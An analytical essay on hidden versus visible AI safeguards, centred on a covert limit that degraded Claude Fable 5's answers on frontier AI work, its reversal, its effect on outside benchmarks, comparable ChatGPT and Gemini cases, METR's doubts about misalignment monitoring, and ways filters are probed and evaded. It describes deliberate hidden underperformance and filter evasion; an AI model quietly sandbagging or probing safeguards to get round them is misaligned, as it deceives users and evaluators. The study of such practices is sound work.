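The system card's fourth area was the development of frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for a model's first and largest round of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself instead of passing them to another model, but less well. According to the original wording, which Willison quotes, the safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

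Anthropic gave three examples of methods for weakening the answers, but did not specify in the passage which kinds of request would get which method. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, such as by adding an instruction the user never sees. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the service adds to the model's internal calculations while the model is writing, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so a service can switch the change on for some requests and off for others.

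In the card's section on model welfare, which covers whether its models might have experiences that matter, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress, but that the launched version did not increase apparent distress. Evidently, it was not easy to weaken a model without obvious damage. Some users might have noticed something wrong even if they weren't notified, but they would have had no way to identify the cause.

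Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The affected share of those organisations' own traffic could be much higher. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Claude as much as everyone else, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their traffic (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Companies that build AI models probably use Claude more than average, so the true share would be lower, but it could still be large.

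The estimate also doesn't measure how often the safeguard would have affected people it wasn't meant for. mkotlikov makes this point in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* and adds that customers couldn't check the estimate, because Anthropic had not published its definition of frontier development and the safeguard left no trace that they could count. Anthropic later wrote that hidden safeguards had let it launch with "very few false positives", but it did not give a rate.

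### How people found it, and what they got wrong

Jonathon Ready, a developer with a small travel app, wrote about the passage on release day, and Willison linked to Ready's post the next day. The passage was in Section 1.5 of the card, part of the introduction, so anyone who read the card from the start would have reached it fairly soon, though Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes it as buried. A customer who had read only the launch post had no reason to look for it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls the omission "quite misleading", since Anthropic had introduced its list of three as the areas its classifiers covered.

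Readers and reporters soon mixed up the four safeguards. A commenter under the LessWrong post argued that a hidden limit was a poor way to stop China from copying Claude, but Anthropic had made the safeguard against distillation (copying a model through its answers) visible from the start. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* gives the impression that researchers caught Fable 5 quietly passing requests to a lesser model. The critics were quoting Anthropic's own card, in which the company had written that requests would not go to another model. Ready reported the 0.03% as a share of developers, when it was a share of traffic.

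In June, Anthropic replaced one mechanism with another, but these errors in the news coverage could mislead readers. A reader of Engadget could conclude that the change only added a notice to an existing switch.

### Objections to the hidden limit

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for everyone else's. That objection applies equally to a limit that users can see. Willison welcomed the later change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

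Other objections were specifically to not telling users when the safeguard applied. Ready had trained a custom search-ranking model for the travel app, the sort of work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago. If Claude gave bad advice on it, Ready could not tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had applied. Anthropic had given examples of frontier development but had not clearly defined what counted.

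That uncertainty can also discourage use well beyond the 0.03% of traffic that the safeguard changes. The LessWrong author asked friends who work on AI safety whether their research would trigger it. Almost none of them could tell, and they were reluctant to use Fable 5 as a result. This evidence comes from one person's acquaintances on the first day, though, and some of them may have gone back to the model later.

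The same post argues that hiding a safeguard makes its errors harder to correct. When a service tells people that it has blocked them, they complain about wrong blocks, and the company can fix its classifier. With a hidden safeguard, those complaints stop, and the safeguard could slowly expand without outsiders noticing. The argument is good, but it overstates Anthropic's dependence on complaints. The company had also begun to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, so its staff could have checked the records for mistakes. They might have checked less carefully without complaints from customers.

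In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on Interconnects, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert asks why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research as well. Anthropic answered after the reversal that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes longer.

Anthropic's hidden limit was also in tension with its published principles for Claude. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reports that under Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, Claude should make clear when it is not helping fully instead of "deceptively sandbagging its response" (sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability). A developer can train a model to follow that rule and then add a safeguard outside the model that produces the opposite behaviour, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

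### What hidden changes do to outside testing

Independent evaluators measure models so that buyers and governments don't have to rely on the developer's figures. In WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect warned that a secretly weakened model could hinder this work.

Anthropic's own results show that safeguards can lower a model's benchmark score. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so differences in their scores come largely from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. A safeguard stopped Fable 5 in 20.9% of the attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished those tasks. Anthropic could explain the lower score because its software recorded each switch to Opus 4.8. If the safeguard had been hidden, an outside tester would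 have seen the lower score but had no record to explain it.

The tester would probably conclude that the model was worse than it is. That error would be minor for someone comparing prices, but more serious in a test of how well a model can help build other AI models. Safety researchers watch this ability because it could speed up AI development, and Fable 5's hidden limit applied to it. Evaluators working with the developer can avoid this problem, and Anthropic had outside researchers test Mythos 5 before release. A firm that only bought access to Fable 5 would not have had that option.

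Visible safeguards also cause trouble for testers, but the trouble is manageable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how several evaluators dealt with Fable 5:

| Evaluator or test | How often a safeguard intervened | What the evaluators reported |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | About 8% of tasks | One score, with Opus 4.8's answers included |
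| Vals AI | Nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions | Two scores, with Opus 4.8's answers included or counted as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks | Separate scores for tasks that Fable 5 did alone and for all tasks |

The way refusals were counted made a large difference in some subjects. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure, which lowered its rank from 2nd to 94th. Both scores are correct but measure different things, and an evaluator can calculate both only by knowing which model gave each answer.

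Even then, the information was not always easy to find. Evaluators who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had to search its logs for each switch, because the answer itself gave no sign of one. Anthropic had designed the safeguard to be visible, but a person reading only the answers would have missed it.

### The reversal

Within two days of the release, Anthropic told WIRED that it would make the safeguard visible, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. Willison (2026) reproduces a fuller statement from Anthropic's account for developers, in which Anthropic said that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did, and that users would see this every time.

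How much users see depends on where they use the model. Anthropic's own apps show a notice, while the main programming interface by default blocks the request and returns a reason with a category. Developers can choose an automatic switch instead, which is then recorded in the response. That record goes to the developer's software, so if a travel company runs its chatbot on Fable 5, its customers will learn about a switch only if the company shows it to them.

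Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. In a changelog entry, it acknowledged that an earlier version described a different safeguard and listed the passages that changed. The new Section 1.5 lists frontier development, along with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, as areas where a classifier triggers a switch to an Opus model. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the old safeguard.

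The changelog is unusually open for a document of this kind, but it doesn't reproduce the old text. The revised section also omits the 0.03% estimate and says only that the classifiers should not affect "the vast majority of AI development or research". Willison, Ready and Interconnects quote the original wording. A reader of the current card alone can learn that Anthropic changed the safeguard and, from the welfare section, that the first version modified Claude's capabilities as it ran, but not that Anthropic had decided to keep this from users.

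Making the safeguards visible had a drawback. Anthropic's spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers. One commenter on the LessWrong post was soon switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The commenter thought the answer was good and would not have known about the switch without the notice. Another commenter's question about organising software bugs was blocked as a cybersecurity risk. They opened a new chat, explained what had happened and got the help they wanted from Fable 5. Neither account is strong evidence on its own, but the second shows how a notice can help, since the user could try again because they knew that something had gone wrong.

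Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the August update to Fable 5's biology classifier cut blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. This fits the argument that visible errors get corrected. It also means that results from a June test no longer applied to the product customers had in August, which is a problem for evaluators no matter how visible the safeguard is.

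Lambert added a note to the Interconnects article crediting Anthropic for the quick change, but wrote that the change did not fully restore trust. Goldman mentions that developers had already complained earlier in 2026 about unannounced changes to Claude Code that they believed had made the tool worse.

### Would Anthropic have done better to write nothing?

The critics could object so quickly only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard. If the company had left out the paragraph about it, Fable 5's users might have attributed weak answers to ordinary variation in the model's output. Other companies could therefore conclude from the episode that they should disclose less. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that a company might disclose anyway because its own researchers could object to the dishonesty, and because a leak would damage its reputation far more than an admission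 would.

Forethought, a research organisation, worries most about undisclosed changes of this kind. A company can add or remove them much faster than it can retrain a model, and can apply them to a small group or even a single person. In one of Forethought's hypothetical examples, a model trained to be impartial starts to favour one company or government when a classifier detects a certain kind of question.

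Its main proposal is a pledge by AI companies not to use undisclosed changes that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. Employees who discovered a breach could then point to a clear promise. But a ban on undisclosed changes would have allowed the Fable 5 safeguard, because Anthropic had disclosed it. Forethought partly closes this gap by asking companies to disclose such changes prominently, and not in an obscure section of a model card. That would have put the safeguard in the launch post, but users still would not have been told which answers it had weakened.

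### ChatGPT and Gemini

Three cases from other companies involve different combinations of disclosure and notice.

In early December 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot stopped with an error before writing the name "David Mayer". They soon found several other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements by the chatbot, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented a harassment accusation. The names worked normally in OpenAI's programming interface, so the block was probably a filter in the ChatGPT app and not something the model had learned. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the name worked again within days.

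ChatGPT users could plainly see the error, but the message gave no reason and OpenAI had published no list of affected names, which left room for conspiracy theories about who David Mayer was. The pattern in the other names suggests that the restriction may have been meant to prevent the chatbot from repeating false claims about real people. Saying so in the error message would have answered most of the questions.

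OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations in September 2025 was closer to the Fable 5 case. On 2 September, the company announced that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, paying users who had picked the older GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their emotional messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing the system, that it switched models for individual messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

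OpenAI had therefore disclosed its plan before anyone noticed the switch, but it told users about a switch only if they asked, which helps only people who already suspect one. Its purpose also differed from Anthropic's, because it wanted people in distress to get a better answer, and many of them may have. The users who complained still had a reasonable point, since they had chosen one model and received another without being able to tell.

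The evidence on Google's Gemini app is much weaker. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog devoted to AI's faults, collects complaints that an update around 26 August 2026 made the app refuse harmless fiction and a question about converting a document to Markdown. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The app's rating in Google's Play Store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 in the reviews that followed.

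A falling rating shows that people disliked the update, but it doesn't show that Google changed a filter, because a new model that refuses more often would produce many of the same complaints. Reports that half-written answers disappeared point to a separate filter checking the output, but some of those came from AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, rather than the app. The post also gives inconsistent dates for the same user's test report, 9 August in one passage and 9 September in another, and the second is a day after the post appeared. The safest reading is that many users noticed more refusals and that the release notes did not explain them.

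| Case | Disclosed beforehand? | Notice during use? | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's blocked names, 2024 | No | An error without a reason | Users | OpenAI called one block a mistake and removed it |
| ChatGPT's rerouting, 2025 | Yes, in an announcement | Only if the user asked | Paying users | OpenAI explained the system and kept it |
| Fable 5's hidden limit, June 2026 | Yes, in the system card | No | Readers of the card | Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible |
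| Gemini's reported change, August 2026 | Not in the release notes | Refusals and vanishing answers | Users, by their own account | Change in the filters unconfirmed |

In both ChatGPT cases, users found the safeguard because they saw its effect on their screens, but people learned of Fable 5's hidden limit by reading about it. An undisclosed safeguard with no visible effect would not appear in a table like this one, so these cases cannot show how common hidden safeguards are.

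### Safeguards that users never meet

Some safeguards never change an answer, so there is nothing to notify users about. For example, AI companies use software and staff to monitor their models for signs that a model is doing something it should not. Outsiders can judge that monitoring only if the company shows them internal evidence.

In 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read the internal version of a risk report by Anthropic, which included examples left out of the public version. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited,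 not because of the safeguards. The omitted examples led them to suspect that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is the most direct sign that a company's public account of a safeguard looked better than its private one, but it is only a suspicion. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, called their review relatively lightweight, and did not test the monitoring. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions before publication. The public could therefore read METR's doubt about the monitoring, but not the withheld examples behind it.

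Anthropic made much heavier use of its right to redact in METR's next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", much the same concern it had given for weakening Fable 5's answers.

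## Does secrecy make a safeguard work better?

In the two best-documented cases, Stable Diffusion's filter and the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5, the developers gave three reasons for secrecy, and each reason has some merit.

The most common reason for keeping a safeguard secret is that people find it harder to get around a rule they cannot read. natolambert gave this reason for hiding the concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter. The disparaging term for this idea in computer security is "security by obscurity", but even critics accept part of it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, call it correct "in a technical sense", because attackers must first find out how a well-built system works. They accept secrecy as one of several layers of protection but object to making it the main one.

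The Stable Diffusion team also wanted to keep users from seeing the explicit words. A list that blocks pornography is mostly pornographic terms, and Rando and colleagues mention that children were among the model's users.

Anthropic justified the secrecy on grounds of accuracy, writing in a statement after WIRED's report that a hidden safeguard "can be targeted more narrowly" than one that users can probe. It did not explain why, but the reasoning is probably as follows. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and the ones the company wants to stop score above 80. If users see every block, some will adjust their requests until they score 79. To leave a margin, the company may have to block everything above 60, including a lot of harmless work. If users can't tell when the safeguard acts, they can't easily find the threshold, so it can stay at 80.

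### Kerckhoffs's principle and the question of the key

The standard objection to secrecy dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. One was that the system "should be able to be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". An army has to assume that the enemy will eventually capture a manual, so the protection must come from the key, a short secret that the sender and receiver can change whenever they suspect a leak. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* counts this among the main design principles of modern ciphers.

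Kerckhoffs wrote his principle for ciphers, and others later extended it to computer security in general. It requires designers to assume that the enemy knows the design, but it doesn't require them to publish it. A developer can follow the principle and keep a safeguard secret, as long as the safeguard would still work if its design leaked.

Since Kerckhoffs allows a secret key, a developer might argue that a filter's hidden list is the key. The comparison doesn't hold up well:

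| | Cipher key | Hidden word list in a downloaded filter | Classifier on a company's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders guess it? | No, there are too many possible keys | Often, if the subject is obvious | Not directly |
| Who has it? | Sender and receiver | Everyone who downloads the filter, in coded form | The company |
| Can the owner replace it after a leak? | Yes, quickly | Only in future downloads | Yes, though retraining takes time |
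| Do its results give it away? | Not with a good cipher | Yes, gradually | Yes, gradually, and faster if blocks are visible |

Stable Diffusion's list fails on every row of the table. A limited number of short phrases describe nudity and sex, and Rando and colleagues compare recovering them to recovering a weak password. The computing took about a minute on a rented graphics processor and cost less than a dollar. The list had stayed secret for about a month. They also found a general weakness that could be exploited without knowing any of the terms, so keeping the list completely secret would not have prevented it.

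A learned classifier on a company's server is closer to a key, because its rule is spread over a huge set of numbers that nobody could guess and that the company can replace. A developer can also publish the classifier's purpose, categories and error rates without revealing those numbers, whereas publishing a word list reveals the exact rule.

Even when a safeguard's rule is secret, each request it blocks or accepts reveals a little about that rule. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), which applies older principles of secure design to machine learning, concludes that keeping a design secret brings quite limited security gains.

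### Who the secrecy affects

Secrecy is hardest to defend for a filter that people download and run on their own computers. Anyone who wants the images it blocks can switch it off, so the people who keep it running are mostly those who want it to work, and they most need to know what it misses.

The developers could easily have addressed the concern about explicit words by writing "nudity and sexual acts" on the model card and putting the full list in a separate file behind a warning. Rando and colleagues thought the concern was valid but outweighed by the disadvantages of hiding the list.

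Secrecy also distorts outside tests of hosted models, as the Fable 5 case showed, and these tests are hard to interpret even without it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some of these results depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer.

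Rando and colleagues warn that developers could also use the same kind of coded list to conceal censorship, and note that people had raised this concern about OpenAI's undisclosed filter for DALL·E. They cite a post by Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, which also hid the list in its own release.

None of the cases so far proves censorship, including the political words on GitHub Copilot's list, but secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dispel. Goldman reported that after the Fable 5 release, Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the hidden limit strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior". Visible filters can attract the same accusation, but people can at least test them. In Interconnects, Lambert called Fable 5's visible filters for cybersecurity and biology potentially frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and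 criticized the hidden limit more harshly.

Anthropic's accuracy argument is the most interesting of the three because it concerns harmless users. It is also nearly untested, since the company published no false positive rate for the hidden limit. Even if the rate was very low, each error was worse than a visible one, because someone who sees a wrongful block can rephrase the request or use another model, but someone who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it. To justify the secrecy, a company would need to show that its hidden safeguard made far fewer mistakes than a visible one.

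### What mathematical models predict

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, offer what they describe as the first game-theoretic analysis of the question. Their players search systems for flaws. Good players report what they find so that someone can fix it, while bad players exploit or sell it and usually gain more. Examining an open system is free, but examining a closed one has a cost. A player's chance of finding the flaw first is their skill weight divided by the total weight of everyone searching the same system:

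pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / (w(s₁) + w(s₂) + … + w(sₙ))

Here sᵢ is the player's skill, and w is a function that rises with skill.

In a simplified case, suppose a flaw is worth 10 to a criminal and 2 to a researcher, and examining the closed system takes effort equal to 3 on the same scale. The researcher would lose 1 even after finding the flaw, so only the criminal looks. In the open system both look, and if they are equally skilled, the researcher finds the flaw first half the time. Park and Park prove that with enough players, a bad player is more likely to be first in a closed system than in an open one. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no player would gain by changing their choice.

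In this model, "closed" also includes systems whose owners might sue researchers, so a company with a secret filter could improve its position by promising not to sue and paying for reports.

The result depends on flaws being fixable. Park and Park count a system as safer when a good player finds the flaw first, because reporting it should lead to a repair. They acknowledge that AI tools now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and expect this to strengthen their result, since researchers would have less reason to search closed systems. They may be right about who finds a flaw first, but if nobody repairs it, the good player's discovery doesn't protect anyone, and publishing the details could do harm.

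Research on strategic classification studies people who change what they submit to get the decision they want, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their score. Its results are mixed on whether secrecy helps. *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) defines a "price of transparency" as the designer's cost when users know the algorithm, divided by the cost when they don't, so a price of 2 would mean that openness doubles the cost. In this model, only users who know the algorithm can game it.

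Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, drop that assumption. In their model, applicants estimate a secret rule from other people's results and then try to game their estimate. The "price of opacity" is the difference between two error rates:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The effect of secrecy is the firm's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate, f̂, of its rule f, minus its error rate when they know f. If the firm misjudges 15% of applicants under secrecy and 10% under openness, secrecy raises its error rate by 5 percentage points. Small errors in the estimate can cause large increases, because many applicants change just enough to cross the line where they think it is, and all of them end up on the wrong side of the real one. Secrecy can also sometimes lower the error rate. In experiments with loan data, secrecy did the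 most harm to applicants with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, assume that people judge a secret rule by its past versions. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when people give more weight to older versions. If γ is 0.9, the decision-maker makes roughly ten times as many mistakes.

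*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) suggests why the results differ. When a rule has a random element, hiding it helps against opponents whose interests are entirely opposed to the designer's, but revealing it works better when their interests partly overlap. A safety filter faces both kinds of people. A novelist whose love scene triggers the filter would probably revise the scene if the rule were clear, but someone seeking illegal images would use the same information to evade the filter. These theoretical models give each person one attempt, while a chatbot user can try again within seconds, so a real filter's rule is probably easier to learn.

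### How long the advantage lasts

Repeated attempts are central to Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. Secrecy works best against a first attack, Swire argues, and much less well when attackers can probe a defence cheaply and learn from each attempt. Swire also separates how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders. Applied to safety filters, the four combinations might look like this:

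| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | A statement that the filter ignores violence | Details of a flaw that many builders need to fix |
| **Helps defenders little** | A term that anyone would guess, such as "nude" | The exact settings of a filter that only one company runs |

According to Swire, disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, when nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and when no central authority can install a better defence. All three conditions apply to an open-weight filter. A company that runs its own filter can improve it for everyone at once, so it has a stronger case for keeping the settings secret, at least until users have probed them.

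Direct evidence on how disclosure affects attempts to evade AI filters is hard to find, and the closest comes from ordinary software. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. If a vendor had a steady 1% chance of fixing a secret flaw each day, half of such flaws would still be open after about 69 days. Disclosure would raise the daily chance to about 2.5% and cut that time to about 28 days.

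Disclosure can also set off attacks. *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2016) reports that full disclosure leads to attacks but that the attacks end sooner. Secrecy doesn't prevent attacks, however. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) reports that attacks on secret flaws rise slowly until publication and then fall quickly. It also reports that attacks spiked when a vendor repaired a flaw that had not been public, probably because the repair showed attackers where to look.

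These findings support disclosure for software that a vendor actively maintains. The case for disclosure is weaker when developers leave a safeguard unchanged, as CompVis did with Stable Diffusion's filter.

Wikipedia moderates content partly with edit filters, which check changes to articles before they appear and can tag a change, warn the editor or reject it. *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) studied all 954 filters created for the English edition up to January 2019, of which 593 were hidden from the public. The original plan was to hide every filter, but the community objected. Wikipedia's guideline allows hiding a filter "only where necessary", for example against a persistent vandal who would study the filter to get around it.

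Only 15% of the hidden filters were still running, compared with 30% of the public ones. This fits the view that secrecy helps only temporarily, but many hidden filters target one person's campaign and would be short-lived anyway. The study did not measure whether vandals evaded public filters more often. It found that filter managers sometimes hid filters for general vandalism, although the guideline reserves hiding for difficult cases, and that they usually made these filters public eventually.

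### Between full disclosure and full secrecy

Even Wikipedia's hidden filters are only partly secret. *Wichtige Fragen*, a file of research notes, quotes a policy requiring every filter to show a brief description of what it targets, including in any error message. Editors can therefore learn what kind of edit a filter targets without seeing the exact pattern it matches.

AI developers could likewise publish a filter's purpose, categories and measured error rates but keep the trigger terms private. Hall and colleagues would also have them state clearly what the safeguard does not cover, just as security engineers describe which threats a system can withstand. Stable Diffusion's developers could have fixed the most harmful omission with one sentence explaining that the filter checked for sexual content but not violence. Attackers would have learned almost nothing from it that they couldn't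 discover by testing one picture.

Outsiders still can't check whether the description matches the deployed list. They also can't use a category to predict odd mistakes, such as blocking harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit. Error rates help, but they depend on the test material, and Hall and colleagues warn that people tend to game a measure once they know decisions depend on it. A developer could tune a filter to do well on the published test without improving it in everyday use.

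Vetted researchers could check a secret safeguard if they had access to its private details. Wikipedia's *Edit filter noticeboard/Archive 3* records the community's agreement to create a role that lets people read hidden filters but not change them. According to Wikipedia's edit filter helper page, an administrator can, without notice, remove the role from anyone who shares private details with unauthorised people.

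Vetted access works on Wikipedia partly because the community sets the rules for it. An AI company usually chooses its own reviewers and can limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR. Hall and colleagues report that some AI researchers have been told to redact findings, and that the terms of many AI tools prohibit or discourage the work needed to find flaws. Builders who aren't vetted must still trust the reviewers' conclusions. Vetting makes little sense for a filter that users download, because they already have the file.

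The third compromise is to delay disclosure. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the developer time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Hall and colleagues describe some form of staged disclosure as widely accepted in computer security, although people still disagree about the timing.

Coordinated disclosure is harder to apply to AI safeguards, partly because it isn't always clear whom to tell. If a model repeats private text from its training data, the developer, the owner of the data and the person it describes may all have a claim to know, and their interests may conflict. There may also be no complete repair, and a developer cannot install one in copies that people have already downloaded. If researchers had to wait until every copy of an open-weight filter was repaired, they could never publish. A fixed deadline avoids that, but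 some people will still be running the faulty version when the details come out.

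## How can one release keep its safeguards and documentation consistent?

Several of the errors around Stable Diffusion's filter began when someone manually wrote out information that already existed elsewhere. Programmers usually avoid this problem by keeping each piece of information in one place and generating everything else from it. A team that releases a model can do the same for its safeguards, mostly with tools it already has.

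### One file for the filter and its documentation

For a filter that works from a list of concepts, the master copy can be a short text file with one entry per concept. Each entry gives the concept's wording, its threshold and whether it is a blocking or a special care concept. One script reads the file, runs each concept's wording through CLIP's text encoder and writes the embeddings that ship with the filter. A second script reads the same file and writes the table in the model card. Deleting an entry then removes the concept from both the filter and the card in the next release.

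LAION came close to having such a file. It kept its list in safety_settings.yml, which both people and programs can read, but nothing linked that file to the filter. Bumblebee's rewrite of the filter loads the original embeddings instead of keeping its own copy, which is half of the practice. Developers who also generate a safety filter's documentation this way are hard to find.

The model card should link to the master file and give its checksum, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one letter changes the checksum, so readers can tell whether their list is the one the card describes. C4's card links to its word list without naming a version, and a checksum would have let readers identify the version Google used.

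A developer who keeps the list of terms private can still publish a checksum, so vetted reviewers can confirm they received the right file. The developer should first add a long string of random characters to the file. Otherwise, anyone who guessed the whole list could use the checksum to confirm the guess.

### Tests, changelogs and error rates

A checksum identifies the list but doesn't prove that the filter's embeddings came from it. An automatic test can check the embeddings against the list each time someone proposes a change, and reject the change if they don't match.

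For Stable Diffusion's filter, the test would run each published phrase through the text encoder and compare the result with the stored embedding. The cosine similarity should be 1. Rando and colleagues recovered the hidden words with the same comparison. LAION's file would fail because it has five special care phrases for three embeddings. The wrong guess "naked person" would fail with a similarity of 0.93. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so the test could accept any similarity of at least 0.999, which would still reject all three wrong guesses.

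Another test can check the special care rule with invented scores instead of pictures. If a picture's similarity to a concept is 0.205 and the concept's threshold is 0.21, the filter should block the picture if it also matches a special care concept and pass it otherwise. A filter built from the reversed pseudocode would get both cases wrong. The developers could then repeat the test with the filter's adjustable starting value raised to 0.05. The original code would fail the repeated test because it becomes more lenient toward pictures of children at that setting.

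A learned classifier has no list to compare with the documentation, so its developer has to compare measured error rates with the published ones. If the documentation gives a false positive rate of 2%, the classifier should block about 20 of 1,000 harmless test requests. If a new version blocks 60, the developer should fix the classifier or correct the documentation before releasing it.

A dated changelog lets users see what changed between versions. A repository's automatic history shows which lines changed, but often not what the change means for users. An entry such as "the filter no longer treats these two groups of pictures more strictly" is much more useful. Anthropic's changelog for the Fable 5 system card listed the replaced passages but not their old wording. The company could have preserved that wording by keeping earlier versions of the card online.

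### What Rando and colleagues recommended

Rando and colleagues made five recommendations in 2022 for open and closed releases alike, drawing on common practice in computer security. Developers have taken them up unevenly:

| Recommendation | Uptake |
|---|---|
| Document safeguards openly | Partial: 8 of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed which safeguards they had added |
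| Publish known failures and keep the list up to date | Little sign of it for safety filters |
| Have a security policy and a contact for reports | Uneven: the card for Stable Diffusion's own filter has a contact field that nobody filled in |
| Release new models in stages | Not mentioned for any of the ten open-weight model families that Casper and colleagues checked |
| Design for safety from the start, for example by curating the training data | Mentioned for six of those ten families, sometimes in a single sentence |

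The proposed list of known failures is modelled on CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, notes that MITRE, the organisation behind CVE, recognises some machine-learning flaws, but that the existing system has no precedent for many others. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a flaw. Stable Diffusion's filter does not detect violence because it was not designed to, so a security team could reasonably reply that the filter has no flaw, although a builder would still want that limit listed.

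Some flaws also affect several products. The association between Donald Trump and adult material came from CLIP, so other filters that use the same encoder may share it. A report to Stable Diffusion's developers would not reach the people who maintain those filters. *FLARE-AI* describes a formal procedure from computer security for coordinating several vendors, but each vendor first needs someone who responds to reports.

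The procedure should cover errors in both the filter and the documentation, and specify who handles reports and how soon. Wok's proposed correction to the filter's sample code had been pending for almost two years by November 2025. When Rando and colleagues reported their findings, the developers agreed that the filter was far from perfect, but its weights stayed the same.

### Bills of materials

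A model card is mainly for people to read. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components in a form that programs can read, so a company can search hundreds of products for one faulty part. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the SBOM to parts lists in manufacturing. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also lists models and datasets.

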